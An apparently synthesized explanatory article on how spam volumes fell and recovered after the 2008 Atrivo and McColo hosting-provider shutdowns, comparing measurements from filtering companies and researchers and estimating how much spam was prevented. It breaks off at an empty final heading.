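# Recovery of spam and malware operations after hosting provider shutdowns

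## What does shutting down a hosting provider cut off?

A hosting provider, or host, rents out servers and their connection to the internet. Most hosts will disconnect a customer who uses a server for fraud or spam once complaints come in. A few, called bulletproof hosts, knowingly ignore the complaints. Because complaining about individual customers doesn't work against these hosts, opponents have sometimes targeted the whole company, either by persuading the larger networks that carry its traffic to drop it or by having the authorities seize its machines. Such a shutdown takes every customer offline at once. The standard example is McColo, a host in San Jose, California, that lost its connection on 11 November 2008. Spam fell steeply around the world within hours, then came back over the following months.

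### Bots, controllers and the host

Almost all of that spam came from outside McColo's building, from several hundred thousand ordinary computers, many in people's homes, that malware had infected without their owners' knowledge. Each infected computer is a bot, and a set of bots under one operator is a botnet. The operator runs the botnet through controllers (also called command-and-control servers), which send the bots instructions on what to send and to whom.

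This division of labour was only a few years old. In the first spam botnets, around 2003, the spammer's own servers composed every message and sent it through an infected machine, which served only to hide where the mail came from. According to an April 2008 survey by the security company SecureWorks, spammers gave this up because they had to pay for banks of servers running day and night, and because the routers that households had begun to install made many infected machines unreachable from outside. From about 2004, the controller sent out only a template and a list of addresses, and the bot wrote and delivered the mail itself, so a few rented servers could direct a very large number of bots.

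Srizbi, the largest spam botnet of 2008, was the sending half of Reactor Mailer, a commercial product that a firm named Elphisoft offered to spammers as a service. *The Rise and Fall of Reactor Mailer* (Stern, 2009) describes how the system handled a campaign. A customer created a "task", which the server split into small work units, each holding message templates, data files and a list of addresses. Each bot fetched a unit from the server, sent the mail and reported the results, which the server totaled for the customer. IronPort, the mail-security company where Stern worked, estimated that the system at its peak sent as many as 80 billion messages a day from at least 260,000 bots. At least 25 servers, all at McColo, directed these bots, a ratio of roughly ten thousand bots per server.

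The bots opened these connections themselves, which made the connections hard to block from anywhere but McColo's end. Lewis (2008), in *McColo*, a thread on the mailing list of North American network operators, pointed out that operators could see a machine taking orders from McColo only if it was in their own network. Blocking McColo's addresses locally would cut off those few machines but would not stop mail from infected machines elsewhere. Stopping the orders for everybody meant cutting them off at McColo's end.

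### What the cut reaches, and what it leaves alone

A host reaches the rest of the internet through upstream providers, larger networks that sell it connectivity. McColo had two, Global Crossing and Hurricane Electric. An upstream provider announces to neighbouring networks that it can deliver traffic to the host's addresses. Once the last provider withdraws its announcement, the host's servers keep running, but traffic from outside has no route to them.

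*Unprecedented Drop in Spam* (Warner, 2008) described the effect on the bots the day after the shutdown. A bot that cannot find its controller finishes its current task, then sits idle and periodically tries to reach the controller again. Spam therefore stops because the bots have no new instructions, but the computers remain infected. *Botnets Still Fighting McColo Hangover* (Hines, 2008) reported that the security firm FireEye had observed more than 450,000 bots still trying to reach controllers that had gone offline. Any server that those bots accepted as their controller could have given them new instructions.

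A shutdown also leaves the operators free, with their software and most of their money. McColo did house payment systems for online pharmacies, so some income presumably stopped for a while. Stewart (2009), who directed malware research at SecureWorks, stressed that the owners of a botnet and the spammers who rent it are usually separate. Most of the big botnets had simple web interfaces, and a spammer whose rented botnet stopped working could move the same campaign to another one. Botnets that did not depend on McColo suddenly sent much more spam in November 2008, which led Stewart to believe that many spammers had switched.

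The operators lost their connection to their bots, and how much that mattered depended on the malware already on the infected machines. According to Stewart in Computerwoche's *hosting firm takedown bags 500 000 bots*, the bots of Rustock, another large botnet, had no fallback for finding a new controller, whereas Srizbi's would try other domain names. Paul Ferguson of the security company Trend Micro, one of the researchers who had documented McColo's customers, told Computerworld's *Hosting firm shutdown forces botnets to relocate* (2008) that it was "almost a given" that the operators would set up elsewhere. He still thought the shutdown was worthwhile, because moving costs operators money and researchers can watch it happen.

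### Atrivo, September 2008

Seven weeks before the McColo shutdown, a similar campaign forced Atrivo offline. Atrivo was a San Francisco host that also traded as Intercage. The research group HostExploit had published a study of crime on Atrivo's network, and the bad publicity led its upstream providers to drop it. The last of them, Pacific Internet Exchange, belonged to a friend of Atrivo's head, Emil Kacperski. It disconnected Atrivo on the night of 20 September, after the anti-spam organisation Spamhaus blacklisted more than a thousand of the provider's addresses and its customers threatened to leave.

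Atrivo then found another provider, UnitedLayer. Softpedia's *The Intercage depeering whack-a-mole game continues* (2008) put the outage at 72 hours, but Morrow (2008), in *Atrivo/Intercage*, listed working routes to the company on the afternoon of 22 September, less than two days after the cut. UnitedLayer required Atrivo to drop Esthost, an Estonian hosting company that Kacperski said brought in between a quarter and a half of Atrivo's revenue. But Global Crossing, which had already disconnected Atrivo from its own network, filtered the Atrivo traffic that came through UnitedLayer, making about three quarters of the websites at Atrivo unreachable. UnitedLayer dropped Atrivo within days.

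By then Esthost was back online through a Russian provider, and its traffic still crossed Global Crossing's network by an indirect route. Spam had recovered even faster. IronPort saw a significant drop in spam when Atrivo went down, but other spammers had made up the difference within three days, according to Computerworld's *Spam plummets after hosting service shuttered* (2008).

Some of Atrivo's customers went to McColo. Spamhaus' *Another one bytes the dust* cites investigators' reports that many of the controllers at McColo had started out at Atrivo. It does not date the moves, and some may have happened before Atrivo was shut down in September. Still, shutting down McColo in November achieved more partly because McColo had taken in Atrivo's customers.

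### McColo, 10 to 16 November 2008

McColo had American addresses and servers, but Spamhaus said it was controlled from Moscow. Its customers ran botnet controllers, fake pharmacies, sites with images of child sexual abuse, and a server holding more than 500,000 stolen bank and card accounts. Ferguson and nine other researchers had worked on the company for up to two years, complaining through the proper channels. McColo did not always respond, and when it did, it changed only the address of a single domain.

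Brian Krebs, who wrote the *Washington Post*'s Security Fix blog, had spent four months collecting evidence from the security industry. According to a report forwarded by Evron (2008) in *McColo*, Krebs sent it on Monday 10 November to the two providers that managed more than 90 percent of McColo's connection. Both stopped serving McColo the next day, which shut it down. "We don't want that on our network," Hurricane Electric's director of infrastructure told CRN (*ISP McColo Shut Down After Connection Found To Spammers*).

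IronPort recorded the loss of connection at 1:30 pm in California on Tuesday 11 November, and HostExploit gives the same moment, 4:30 pm on the US east coast, for Hurricane Electric's withdrawal. *How much did shutting down McColo help?* (Clayton 2009) puts it late on Tuesday evening in Britain, which is consistent. Spamhaus, however, says that the two providers shut off all routing on Wednesday 12 November. Time zones alone do not explain the difference, because 1:30 pm in California was still Tuesday everywhere west of Moscow. More likely, the cut came in two steps. When Hurricane Electric withdrew, HostExploit noted that Global Crossing was still carrying McColo and assumed it would follow. If it did so after 4 pm in California, it was already 12 November in London. This is a guess, because none of these accounts gives the hour when Global Crossing acted.

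Every account that lists the botnets controlled from McColo includes Srizbi and Rustock, and several add Mega-D, also called Ozdok. Clayton mentions six major botnets. Softpedia's *A few hours of uptime were enough* (2008) includes Pushdo, the malware that installed the Cutwail spam bot, but Stewart found that the shutdown barely affected Cutwail. MediaBUZZ (2010) adds Asprox, Gheg and Bobax. Including Bobax looks like a mistake, because Stewart reports that it used a different, non-criminal host, which shut off the botnet's controllers on 18 December. The sizes below are SecureWorks' estimates from April 2008.

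| Botnet | Bots | Messages it could send per day | Controllers at McColo? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srizbi | 315,000 | 60 billion | Yes |
| Rustock | 150,000 | 30 billion | Yes |
| Mega-D (Ozdok) | 35,000 | 10 billion | Yes |
| Cutwail (Pushdo) | 125,000 | 16 billion | Disputed; little affected |
| Bobax (Kraken) | 185,000 | 9 billion | Probably not |

The first three could together send 100 billion messages a day, about three quarters of the capacity of all the botnets that SecureWorks could measure. Capacity is an upper limit, and actual mailings varied widely from day to day, but the figure gives an idea of how much depended on one company's two contracts.

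McColo came back online on Saturday 15 November through a bandwidth reseller, Giglinx, which connected it to the San Jose node of the Swedish-based carrier Telia. Security researchers complained, and Telia cancelled the routing after what Spamhaus calls a few hours, though the connection may have lasted rather longer. Lewis, writing just after midnight on the US east coast, reported a brief burst of activity from Srizbi 12 to 24 hours earlier, which would mean Saturday morning in California at the latest. The message quoted by Nussbacher (2008), in *McColo*, shows Ferguson still asking about the Telia link at 7:22 that evening, though Ferguson may have been reading an out-of-date public routing report. By mid-morning on Sunday the routes were gone, apart from a leftover at a Los Angeles exchange point that Kuenzler (2008), in *McColo*, noticed and filtered out.

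Spamhaus saw bots controlled from McColo sending spam again while the link was up. Going by Lewis's figures, the revival seems to have been modest, with Srizbi at perhaps a tenth of its former level and Mega-D and Rustock still more than 95 percent down. Even so, the episode is good evidence that the shutdown had destroyed little. The controllers were intact in San Jose, the bots were still trying to connect to them, and at least some bots resumed sending spam as soon as the connection returned. Some operators also used those hours to redirect bots to controllers elsewhere.

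### Four measures of an interruption

People who ask how long a shutdown "worked" may be asking about any of four quantities, and these can differ by months.

Depth is how far activity falls, as a share of its earlier level. If a mail server that received 100 spam messages a minute now receives 40, the depth is 60 percent, however long the drop lasts.

The return of controllers must be measured separately for each botnet, as the time until its bots can again get commands from a working server. Spam volume may stay low even then, because the operator may regain only a fraction of the bots.

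After the Atrivo shutdown, spam from all sources combined returned to its earlier level in three days, although the host itself was still struggling to stay connected.

Spam volume can recover without the return of the operators who lost their servers, because others may take their place. Stewart's account of November 2008 shows how this could happen. If the spammers who had rented Srizbi and Rustock moved their campaigns to botnets such as Cutwail, the amount of spam could rise again while the owners of Srizbi and Rustock were still locked out of their own machines.

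## How far did spam fall when McColo went offline?

Within a day of McColo's disconnection, attempts to deliver spam fell by about 60 percent. Spamhaus saw a decline of about the same size, but it had come across reports ranging from 5 to 90 percent. It thought this range was too wide to reflect real differences between networks. People had counted different things, and some had counted only the mail left after their own filters had removed most of the botnet mail.

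The measured effect of a shutdown on spam may vary greatly depending on whether spam is counted when a computer connects to deliver it, when it reaches the content filter, or when it lands in an inbox. The receiving server can refuse a connection if the computer's address is on a blocklist, a list of addresses known or presumed to send spam. The server may also use greylisting, which means temporarily turning away unfamiliar senders. Proper mail servers try again later, but most spammers don't. A content filter then examines the messages that get through, and those it accepts reach an inbox.

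### The published figures

The best-known figures come from filtering companies and universities that handle a lot of mail. Google's come from Postini, its filtering service for businesses, which processed more than two billion mail connections a day, according to Google's *2008* (2009). At the University of Washington, John, Moshchuk and colleagues were already monitoring the spam sent to about 200,000 addresses (*Studying Spamming Botnets Using Botlab*). Illinois News Bureau interviewed the security officer of the University of Illinois, which received 30 to 60 million spam messages a day. *Spam Volume Drops When ISPs Terminate McColo* (Claburn, 2008) compares one day's figure from SpamCop, a spam-reporting service, with the October average.

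Microsoft published an engineer's quick estimate in a blog post, *Major spam operation goes offline, spam plummets*, and a slightly higher figure in *Microsoft Security Intelligence Report* (Boscovich, Canavor and colleagues, 2009). The mail-security company Marshal8e6 first measured a drop of 70 percent, then described it as "over 50%" in a January press release (Marshal8e6, 2009). *Spam Back to 80 Percent Pre-McColo* (Hines, 2008) gives an estimate from the security company Symantec, and eWeek's *Malware, Spam Dip in November* gives one from Fortinet, another security company.

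| Measured by | Fall | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (Postini) | 70% | Spam to business customers | Google |
| University of Illinois | About 70% | Spam arriving on campus | Illinois News Bureau |
| University of Alabama at Birmingham | 65–70% | Spam collected for research, morning of 12 November | Warner |
| Marshal8e6 | 70%, later "over 50%" | Spam to a sample of domains worldwide | Hines; Marshal8e6 |
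| SpamCop | 60% | Messages per second over 24 hours, against October | Claburn |
| Spamhaus | About 60% | Raw delivery attempts | Spamhaus |
| University of Washington | Almost 60% | Spam arriving at the university | John and colleagues |
| Symantec | 50% | Overall spam | Hines |
| IronPort | 41% | Average volume, against October | Computerworld |
| Microsoft | 40%, later 46% | All mail reaching its servers; later, spam | Microsoft; Boscovich and colleagues |
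| Fortinet | 37% | Overall spam, in a report on November | eWeek |

The estimates differ partly because they average over different lengths of time. Warner reported that the rate at SpamCop dropped abruptly from 30 messages a second to about 8, a fall of 73 percent. The rate then rose slightly but stayed below 15 for the whole of the next day. Claburn gave a 24-hour average of 11.9, a fall of 60 percent.

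IronPort's numbers show a similar gap. In an alert on Wednesday morning, the company told customers that almost two thirds of all spam had disappeared on Tuesday afternoon, and *Host of Internet Spam Groups is Cut Off* (Krebs, 2008) gives 66 percent as of that evening. The 41 percent comes from the same Wednesday, when IronPort's product manager, Nilesh Bhandari, compared 112 billion messages a day with an October average of 190 billion. This lower number might include some hours from before the cut, but that can't be the whole explanation, because four months later, in *Report Says Spam Arms Race Escalating*, Bhandari still put the level after McColo at 100 to 120 billion messages a day, down 40 to 50 percent from 200 billion in October. But *New tack cuts spam drastically* (Menn, 2008) cites filtering companies that said spam was still down by about two thirds on Thursday, at some 60 billion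 messages a day. These totals are inconsistent, perhaps because each company estimates the world's spam from its own customers' mail.

Averaging over a longer period can make the drop look much smaller still. If Fortinet compared all of November with October, a 60 percent drop beginning late on November 11 would appear as 38 percent, because eleven of the month's thirty days came before it. This is a guess about Fortinet's method, but the result is very close to the 37 percent drop Fortinet reported.

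Other companies reported the share of mail that was spam, which can't be compared directly with the figures in the table. At the filtering company MX Logic, the share fell from 85 percent on Tuesday to 64.1 percent on Wednesday. If the amount of legitimate mail stayed the same, spam fell by more than two thirds, from 85 messages for every 15 legitimate ones to about 27.

This conversion is accurate only if the volume of legitimate mail stays constant. Stephane's *Analysis of spam volume since the McColo Corp affair* gives both the spam share and the change in total mail for Altospam, a company that filters mail for businesses. Between 11 and 12 November, the spam share there fell from 91.81 to 74.13 percent and total mail fell by 36 percent. Converting the share alone would suggest that spam fell by 74 percent. Including the drop in total mail gives a fall of about 48 percent and means that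 legitimate mail must have doubled overnight.

The most extreme reports are weak evidence about McColo. In a reply to the message that Evron had forwarded, one operator reported that delivery attempts fell from about 400,000 a day to fewer than 40,000, or about 90 percent, the top of Spamhaus's range. But this operator was counting from 5 November, six days before the shutdown, and most of the spam had seemed to come from compromised web servers. Another operator, quoted by Corbin (2008) in *McColo and SPAM*, reported on 5 December that they had seen no decrease at all. By then some of the spam had returned elsewhere, though filtering could also explain the lack of a decrease.

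### What filtering hides

Spamhaus attributed the low figures to its blocklists, which it said already stopped most botnet mail at the connection. An organisation that used them and counted only the spam that got through would see little change when botnets stopped sending. To measure the full drop, it would also have to count refused connections. Spamhaus treated a fall of more than 30 percent in delivered spam as a sign that an organisation was not filtering connections, and advised it to start because the drop would not last.

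Some operators received much less mail after the shutdown but delivered about as much to users as before. The Microsoft engineer measured a 40 percent drop in mail reaching the company's servers, but the amount delivered to users stayed about the same. Bergman (2008) reported in *McColo and SPAM* that mail reaching one system had fallen from more than 200,000 messages a day to 50,000 by early December, while the system accepted about 1,000 a day before and after. At Illinois, where spam fell by around 70 percent, the security officer expected a typical user to notice nothing. Waters (2008), in *mail traffic*, already blocked most bot spam with greylisting and a blocklist of infected computers, and could not report a drop like SpamCop's and did not expect one.

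Microsoft's and Bergman's delivery figures include legitimate mail, which probably made up most of what they delivered, so they don't rule out some fall in the spam that reached people's inboxes. They do show that a very large drop in incoming spam can barely change the total amount of mail delivered after filtering.

An example with invented numbers shows how this happens. A mail server receives 1,000 spam messages an hour, 800 from bots and 200 from other sources. Its blocklist catches 95 percent of the bot spam but only 25 percent of the rest, and its content filter then catches 90 percent of what remains. A host shutdown stops three quarters of the bot spam but none of the rest.

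| Spam messages per hour (invented) | Before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arriving from bots | 800 | 200 | 75% |
| Arriving from other sources | 200 | 200 | 0% |
| All arriving | 1,000 | 400 | 60% |
| Rejected by the blocklist | 810 | 240 | 70% |
| Reaching the content filter | 190 | 160 | 16% |
| Reaching inboxes | 19 | 16 | 16% |

The operator's connection count shows spam falling by 60 percent, but users still get 16 spam messages an hour, down from 19. Blocklist rejections fall by 70 percent, more than spam as a whole, because the blocklist was mainly catching the kind of spam that disappeared.

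### Clayton's British internet provider

Clayton looked for this effect in the records of a medium-sized British internet provider with about 150,000 customers, both individuals and small and medium-sized businesses. Clayton wanted to know whether the missing spam had been hard or easy to block, and said at the conference where the study appeared that its disappearance was worth celebrating only if it had been hard to block.

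The data cover seven weeks, from 6 October to 24 November 2008, including five full weeks before the shutdown and almost two after it. Legitimate mail barely changed over that time, at 1.1 to 1.6 million messages on most weekdays. Spam fell sharply from the middle of the sixth week. Before the shutdown, its volume had swung enormously from day to day, which Clayton took as a sign that a few large senders were responsible for much of it. Most of the swings stopped once those senders were gone.

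The provider used a series of lightweight checks to reject mail before it reached a resource-intensive commercial content filter. The checks included a Spamhaus blocklist, greylisting, and rejection of senders that broke the technical rules for delivering mail. Some customers had stricter checks than others. Before the shutdown, the lightweight checks removed between 32 and 56 percent of the spam, depending on the day. Afterwards they removed about 43 percent, with less variation from day to day.

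Rejections fell much more for two of the checks. One, which the provider used for a few customers, rejected mail to addresses that did not exist. It stopped 900,000 messages on some days before the shutdown but only about 50,000 a day afterwards, a fall of 94 percent from the heaviest days, though less from an ordinary one. Some of McColo's customers had evidently been mailing very long lists of bad addresses. The other check was a blocklist of senders, also used for a small group of customers. Its rejections fell proportionately more than spam as a whole, as in the invented example. The evidence for the blocklist is weaker because the provider kept adjusting it and the usable data covers only the first half of November, which includes just a few days after the shutdown.

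Clayton concluded that anyone who relied entirely on blocklists would have noticed a smaller improvement than someone who used content filtering. Virus Bulletin's *McColo shutdown not felt the same by all recipients* (2009) described the reduction at this provider's last step, the content filter, as "a lot smaller" than the overall reduction, but the percentages do not support that. Clayton gives no single percentage for the fall in total spam, but suppose it was 60 percent. Of every 100 spam messages before the shutdown, between 44 and 68 reached the content filter. Afterwards there would be 40 messages, of which 57 percent, or about 23, reached it. The content filter would therefore have received between 48 and 66 percent less spam, which is roughly the same as the assumed fall in total spam.

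So the provider's customers as a whole did benefit, and the spam that disappeared was, on average, about as hard to block as the spam that remained. This is consistent with Spamhaus's account, which described servers that refused most botnet mail at the connection. The provider's lightweight checks had been letting through about half of all spam. The stricter the filters had been before the shutdown, the more of the drop they hid.

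### Different recipients, different botnets

Even two networks that counted spam the same way could have seen different falls, because the botnets at McColo did not mail everyone equally. In March and April 2008, John and colleagues matched the subject lines of incoming spam at the University of Washington to those of captive bots in their laboratory, and found that Srizbi was sending 35 percent of the university's spam. Mori, Esquivel and colleagues (2009), in *Understanding the World's Worst Spamming Botnet*, identified Srizbi at the University of Wisconsin by the unusual way its bots opened connections. It accounted for only 11 to 15 percent of spam there in roughly the same months, and for 30 to 45 percent at a company in Tokyo between April and July.

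The methods differ, so some of the gap between the two universities may not be real. But Mori and colleagues used one method for both Wisconsin and Tokyo and still found a large difference. They suspected that the difference came from how spammers had collected recipients' addresses. John and colleagues found some evidence for this when they compared the mailing lists of several botnets. The lists overlapped little, and the most similar pair, Kraken and Mega-D, shared 28 percent. Losing Srizbi would therefore have reduced spam much more for some recipients than for others.

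Mori and colleagues also measured a drop of 40 to 50 percent at two Japanese sites, the Tokyo company and a research network. Because the Tokyo records have a gap from August to late December, the comparison there is between the months before August and the following January. Botnets had had time to recover by January, so this isn't really a first-day figure.

DiBenedetto, Massey and colleagues (2009) counted spam senders instead of messages in *Analyzing the aftermath of the McColo shutdown*. They used a large security vendor's reputation data, which records which internet addresses behave like spammers. According to the paper's abstract, the number of spammers decreased, and 87 percent of the regions that sent spam saw some reduction. The 87 percent figure measures how widespread the drop was, not how large, since a region that lost 1 percent of its spammers counts the same as one that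 lost nearly all of them.

The abstract adds that the number of sources identified as spammers kept rising without a break. The two statements may refer to different counts, which would explain the apparent contradiction. A running total of every address caught sending spam can never fall, even when fewer are active on any given day. John and colleagues saw such a total climb steadily to 9.5 million addresses in seven weeks, partly, they thought, because internet providers keep giving the same home computers new addresses. It is a guess that the vendor's data also used a running total. In any case, the number of senders is a poor guide to the amount of mail, and a later statistical model gave a first-week fall of only 17.4 percent in spam-sending addresses.

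### The best estimate

Spamhaus's 60 percent is the best single figure for the drop in total spam. It counts raw delivery attempts, so no blocklist could hide the change, and both SpamCop's 24-hour average and the University of Washington's own mail agree with it. It is accurate only to within about ten percentage points. Google's 70 percent deserves some weight because Postini handled so much mail, but IronPort's and Microsoft's figures, also from very large networks, are lower than Spamhaus's. Microsoft's 40 percent slightly understates the drop in spam because it includes legitimate mail, but that problem doesn't affect its later figure of 46 percent. None of these organisations published a margin of error. By comparison, the shutdown of Atrivo in September had reduced spam by 10 percent, according to Menn.

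Spam from the botnets that McColo hosted fell by much more than 60 percent. Mori and colleagues saw Srizbi's bots disappear on the day of the shutdown from a daily fifteen-minute sample of traffic on a link between the United States and Japan. Total spam fell less because other botnets were still running.

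## How quickly did spam return after McColo?

By Google's count, spam took about four and a half months to return to its previous level after the McColo shutdown, compared with three days after the Atrivo shutdown. Other companies measured a slower recovery. Symantec's count was still 6 percent below its pre-shutdown level around the end of April 2009, and the count by McAfee, an antivirus company, probably did not return to its pre-shutdown level until the end of May.

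### From November to January

Little spam returned in the first two weeks. Computerworld reported that spam volume at IronPort on Thursday 13 November was 58 percent below Monday's, and spam at the British provider that Clayton studied stayed low until the data end on 24 November. On 25 November, *Spam Levels Creep Back Up 2 Weeks After McColo Shutdown* (Prince, 2008) reported that volume had doubled in a week at MessageLabs, a mail-filtering company. Matt Sergeant, an anti-spam technologist there, said the delay occurred because botnet owners had needed time to find a new provider and bandwidth.

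Spam rose much less at IronPort than at MessageLabs. *Spam levels bounce back* (Martin, 2008) puts spam at the end of November at about two thirds of its earlier level at MessageLabs and less than half at IronPort. MessageLabs' figure was double its low point, which was therefore about one third of the earlier level, close to what Google's 70 percent fall would leave. IronPort's level was already 42 percent on 13 November, so it had hardly changed. Perhaps the first botnets to return sent more spam to MessageLabs' customers than to IronPort's.

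In early December the recovery was still far from complete. Paul Kelly (2008) wrote in *McColo and SPAM*, a post to the network operators' mailing list, that spam was gradually coming back. Kelly, who worked for the Irish hosting company Blacknight, based this on traffic to the company's mirror of several blocklists. On 9 December, Marshal8e6 said that spam was at about 40 percent of September's level and had doubled since the last week of November (Hines, 2008, *Mega-D Botnet on the Comeback*).

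Using September as the baseline may understate the recovery. Marshal8e6 first measured a 70 percent fall, to 30 percent of the volume just before the shutdown. If this was the low point it later put at 20 percent of September's level, spam had already dropped by a third between September and early November. In that case, 40 percent of September's level was about 60 percent of the level just before the shutdown.

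On 23 December, Hines reported Symantec's estimate that spam had returned to 80 percent of its earlier volume. Hines also reported that spam's share of all e-mail had risen from a low of 25 percent on 23 November to about 80 percent. If the volume of legitimate mail held steady, that would be a twelvefold increase in spam. But Symantec's estimates that spam fell to 50 percent of its earlier volume and then returned to 80 percent imply an increase of only 1.6 times.

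The volume estimate is safer, partly because Symantec still gave 80 percent in mid-January, according to iTnews' *Spammers still reeling from McColo bust* (2009). Spam's share of e-mail is a poor guide to the recovery because it depends on which messages a company counts. For February 2009, Symantec's *MessageLabs '09 Report* (2009) gives 73.3 percent, while Bowers and Harnett's *State of Spam* (2009), also from Symantec, gives 86 percent. The higher figure includes mail blocked at the connection, which Symantec had left out of that series until then.

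On 26 January, Google announced that spam had risen 156 percent since November. Together with its 70 percent fall, this gives the level in late January as a share of the old one:

- After the shutdown: 1 − 0.70 = 0.30
- In late January: 0.30 × (1 + 1.56) = 0.30 × 2.56 = 0.77

The calculation assumes that Google measured the rise from the low point. If Google had used the average for all of November, which includes eleven normal days, the same rise would have put spam well above its old level, but Google said spam was still down. A day later, Symantec's *January 2009 MessageLabs Intelligence Report* (2009) put MessageLabs' count at 80 to 90 percent.

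### When was it back?

Spam at Google's Postini service began to reach its old volume on individual days around February, according to BetaNews' *Latest Postini spam stats show the post-McColo calm is over*. Google's *Spam data and trends* (2009) uses a stricter test, a seven-day average, and dates the recovery to the second half of March. If dated to 26 March, the recovery took 135 days, slightly longer than the "four months" in Martin (2009), *Spam levels recover*, and the "within four months" in Google's *Q2 2009 Spam Trends* (2009).

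The recovery is harder to date in Symantec's data. In early February, Hines (2009) wrote in *So Long McColo Lows, Oh Well* that Symantec was again seeing as much spam as before the shutdown. But in its *State of Spam Report* (2009), Symantec put the level at 91 percent in April and said it had yet to match the earlier highs. Symantec's next monthly report gave a figure of 94 percent (Symantec, 2009). The company's own later reports are better evidence than a journalist's summary, so the February recovery probably either didn't happen or lasted only a few days.

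McAfee measured the slowest return. It counted an average of 153 billion spam messages a day in 2008 but only 100 billion in March 2009, according to *Spam down but 'zombie' armies growing* (2009). TahawulTech's *McAfee reports huge drop in spam* (2009) puts first-quarter spam 30 percent below the third quarter of 2008. In July, McAfee (2009) announced that volume had risen 141 percent since March and was 20 percent above the previous record, set in October 2008. This implies that March volume was about half of October's (1.20 / 2.41). At the growth rate McAfee reported, roughly a third per month, spam would have passed the October level around the end of May, more than six months after the shutdown.

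| Date | Level | Measured by | Compared with | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 November 2008 | 42% | IronPort | 10 November | Computerworld |
| 25 November | Doubled | MessageLabs | A week earlier | Prince |
| End of November | About 67% | MessageLabs | Before the shutdown | Martin |
| End of November | Under 50% | IronPort | Before the shutdown | Martin |
| 9 December | About 40% | Marshal8e6 | September | Hines |
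| 23 December | 80% | Symantec | Before the shutdown | Hines |
| Mid-January 2009 | As low as 60% | McAfee | Autumn 2008 | iTnews |
| 26 January | 77% (calculated) | Google | Before the shutdown | Google |
| 27 January | 80–90% | MessageLabs | Before the shutdown | Symantec |
| March | About 50% (calculated) | McAfee | October 2008 | McAfee |
| Late March | 100% | Google, seven-day average | Before the shutdown | Google |
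| April report | 91% | Symantec | Before the shutdown | Symantec |
| May report | 94% | Symantec | Before the shutdown | Symantec |

McAfee's recovery date is later partly because its baseline was a record month, which is harder to match than an average one. But Google's date is still the earliest well-supported one, so four and a half to six and a half months is a better estimate for the recovery of total volume than the usual "four months". DiBenedetto and colleagues also found that volume had returned to its earlier level.

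### Two meanings of "recovered"

All of these figures compare spam with its level in autumn 2008. Because spam had been growing for years, recovery could also be measured against the level it would have reached without the shutdown. If the underlying trend was upward, spam would have reached that level later, if at all.

Going by Google's growth rates, spam seems to have needed much longer to catch up with its earlier growth trend than to return to its old level. Spam grew by about 1 percent a day in the first quarter of 2008, by 0.8, 0.3 and 0.01 percent in the next three quarters, and by 1.2 percent in the first quarter of 2009. If it had grown by 1 percent a day after 11 November, it would have reached 3.8 times its old level (1.01^135) by 26 March, so a return to the old level would have been only about a quarter of a full recovery.

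These rates can't be compound growth, however. If they were, the first three would mean that spam increased almost sevenfold between January and the end of September 2008, but Google's quarterly comparisons put the third quarter slightly below the second. Google may have averaged each day's percentage change, which exaggerates growth when volume swings widely. For example, spam that rises 25 percent one day and falls 20 percent the next is back where it started, but its average daily change is plus 2.5 percent.

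The yearly figures give a more believable trend. Google reported 25 percent more spam in 2008 than in 2007. Growth at that pace would have added about 9 percent between November and late March. Even that estimate may be too high, because Google also described spam as fairly constant before the shutdown, and the year's peak had come on 23 April, when Postini blocked an average of 194 messages per user.

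Google's later posts make it possible to follow spam for another year. Google put the second quarter of 2009 at 53 percent above the first and 6 percent above the second quarter of 2008. Google (2009) found the third quarter 8 percent lower than the second and level with a year earlier. Google's *Q1'10 spam & virus trends from Postini* (2010) put the first quarter of 2010 at 12 percent below the previous quarter and 6 percent above the first quarter of 2009. Setting the first quarter of 2009 to 100 gives this index:

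| Quarter | Spam at Postini (first quarter of 2009 = 100) |
|---|---|
| Second quarter 2008 | 144 |
| Third quarter 2008 | 141 |
| First quarter 2009 | 100 |
| Second quarter 2009 | 153 |
| Third quarter 2009 | 141 |
| Fourth quarter 2009 | 120 |
| First quarter 2010 | 106 |

Spam at Postini regained its old level and then gradually declined again. It was only 6 percent higher in the second quarter of 2009 than a year earlier, and no higher in the third, so by early 2010 it had not recovered to the level that growth of 25 percent a year would have produced. The McColo shutdown was probably not the main reason for this shortfall, because growth had already flattened in the summer of 2008 and another host shutdown in June 2009 temporarily cut spam again.

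Adam Swidler, a product marketing manager at Postini, told BetaNews that spammers had probably rebuilt to the volume their businesses needed. This would explain why spam returned to about its old level and then stopped growing. Google suggested in its March post that spammers might instead be holding their botnets below full capacity to avoid drawing attention to a new host. If so, their capacity may have recovered before spam volume did.

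Growth did resume elsewhere. McAfee measured more spam in June 2009 than in any earlier month, and over 20 percent more than in October 2008, according to The Next Web's *Spam now accounts for 92% of all email, all-time record* (2009). Growth of 25 percent a year would have added only 16 percent in those eight months, so McAfee's count had caught up with that trend by June. A count in Infosecurity Magazine's *Spam volumes exceeded pre-McColo levels this year* peaked in July 2009 at almost three times the level just before the shutdown and was still more than twice that level in October. The date of recovery to trend depends heavily on whose customers received the mail and on an unknown growth rate, so recovery to the old level is a much better basis for comparing shutdowns.

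### How much spam was never sent?

The amount of spam that the shutdown prevented is the sum of each day's shortfall from the pre-shutdown level. For example, a day at 30 percent of that level adds 0.7 of a normal day's spam to the total.

Google's figures give three points: 0.30 right after the shutdown, 0.77 on 26 January (76 days later) and 1.00 on 26 March (another 59 days). Assume that spam would otherwise have stayed at its old level and that it rose in a straight line between these points. Then:

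- First 76 days: average gap (0.70 + 0.23) / 2 = 0.465, or 35 days' worth
- Next 59 days: average gap 0.23 / 2 = 0.115, or 7 days' worth

The total is 42 days' worth of spam. If spam stayed flat for the first two weeks, as the November reports suggest, the total rises to 45 days. Allowing for growth of 25 percent a year would add about six days by late March.

The quarterly index suggests a somewhat larger saving. It puts the first quarter of 2009 at 71 percent of the third quarter of 2008, while the straight lines put it at about 84 percent of the old level. Using 71 percent for that quarter raises the total to about 54 days. The same method gives about 32 days up to the end of April on Symantec's figures. On McAfee's, assuming an initial fall of 60 percent, it gives about 78 days, which is probably too high because the baseline is a record month.

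A reasonable estimate is that the McColo shutdown prevented six to eight weeks' worth of spam. At IronPort's October average of 190 billion messages a day, six weeks' worth is about 8 trillion messages. Google estimated that an unprotected user would have received 45,000 spam messages in 2008, so six weeks' worth is about 5,000 per person, most of which filters would have stopped. The reduction would be smaller if some spammers postponed their mailings instead of cancelling them.

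### What people expected

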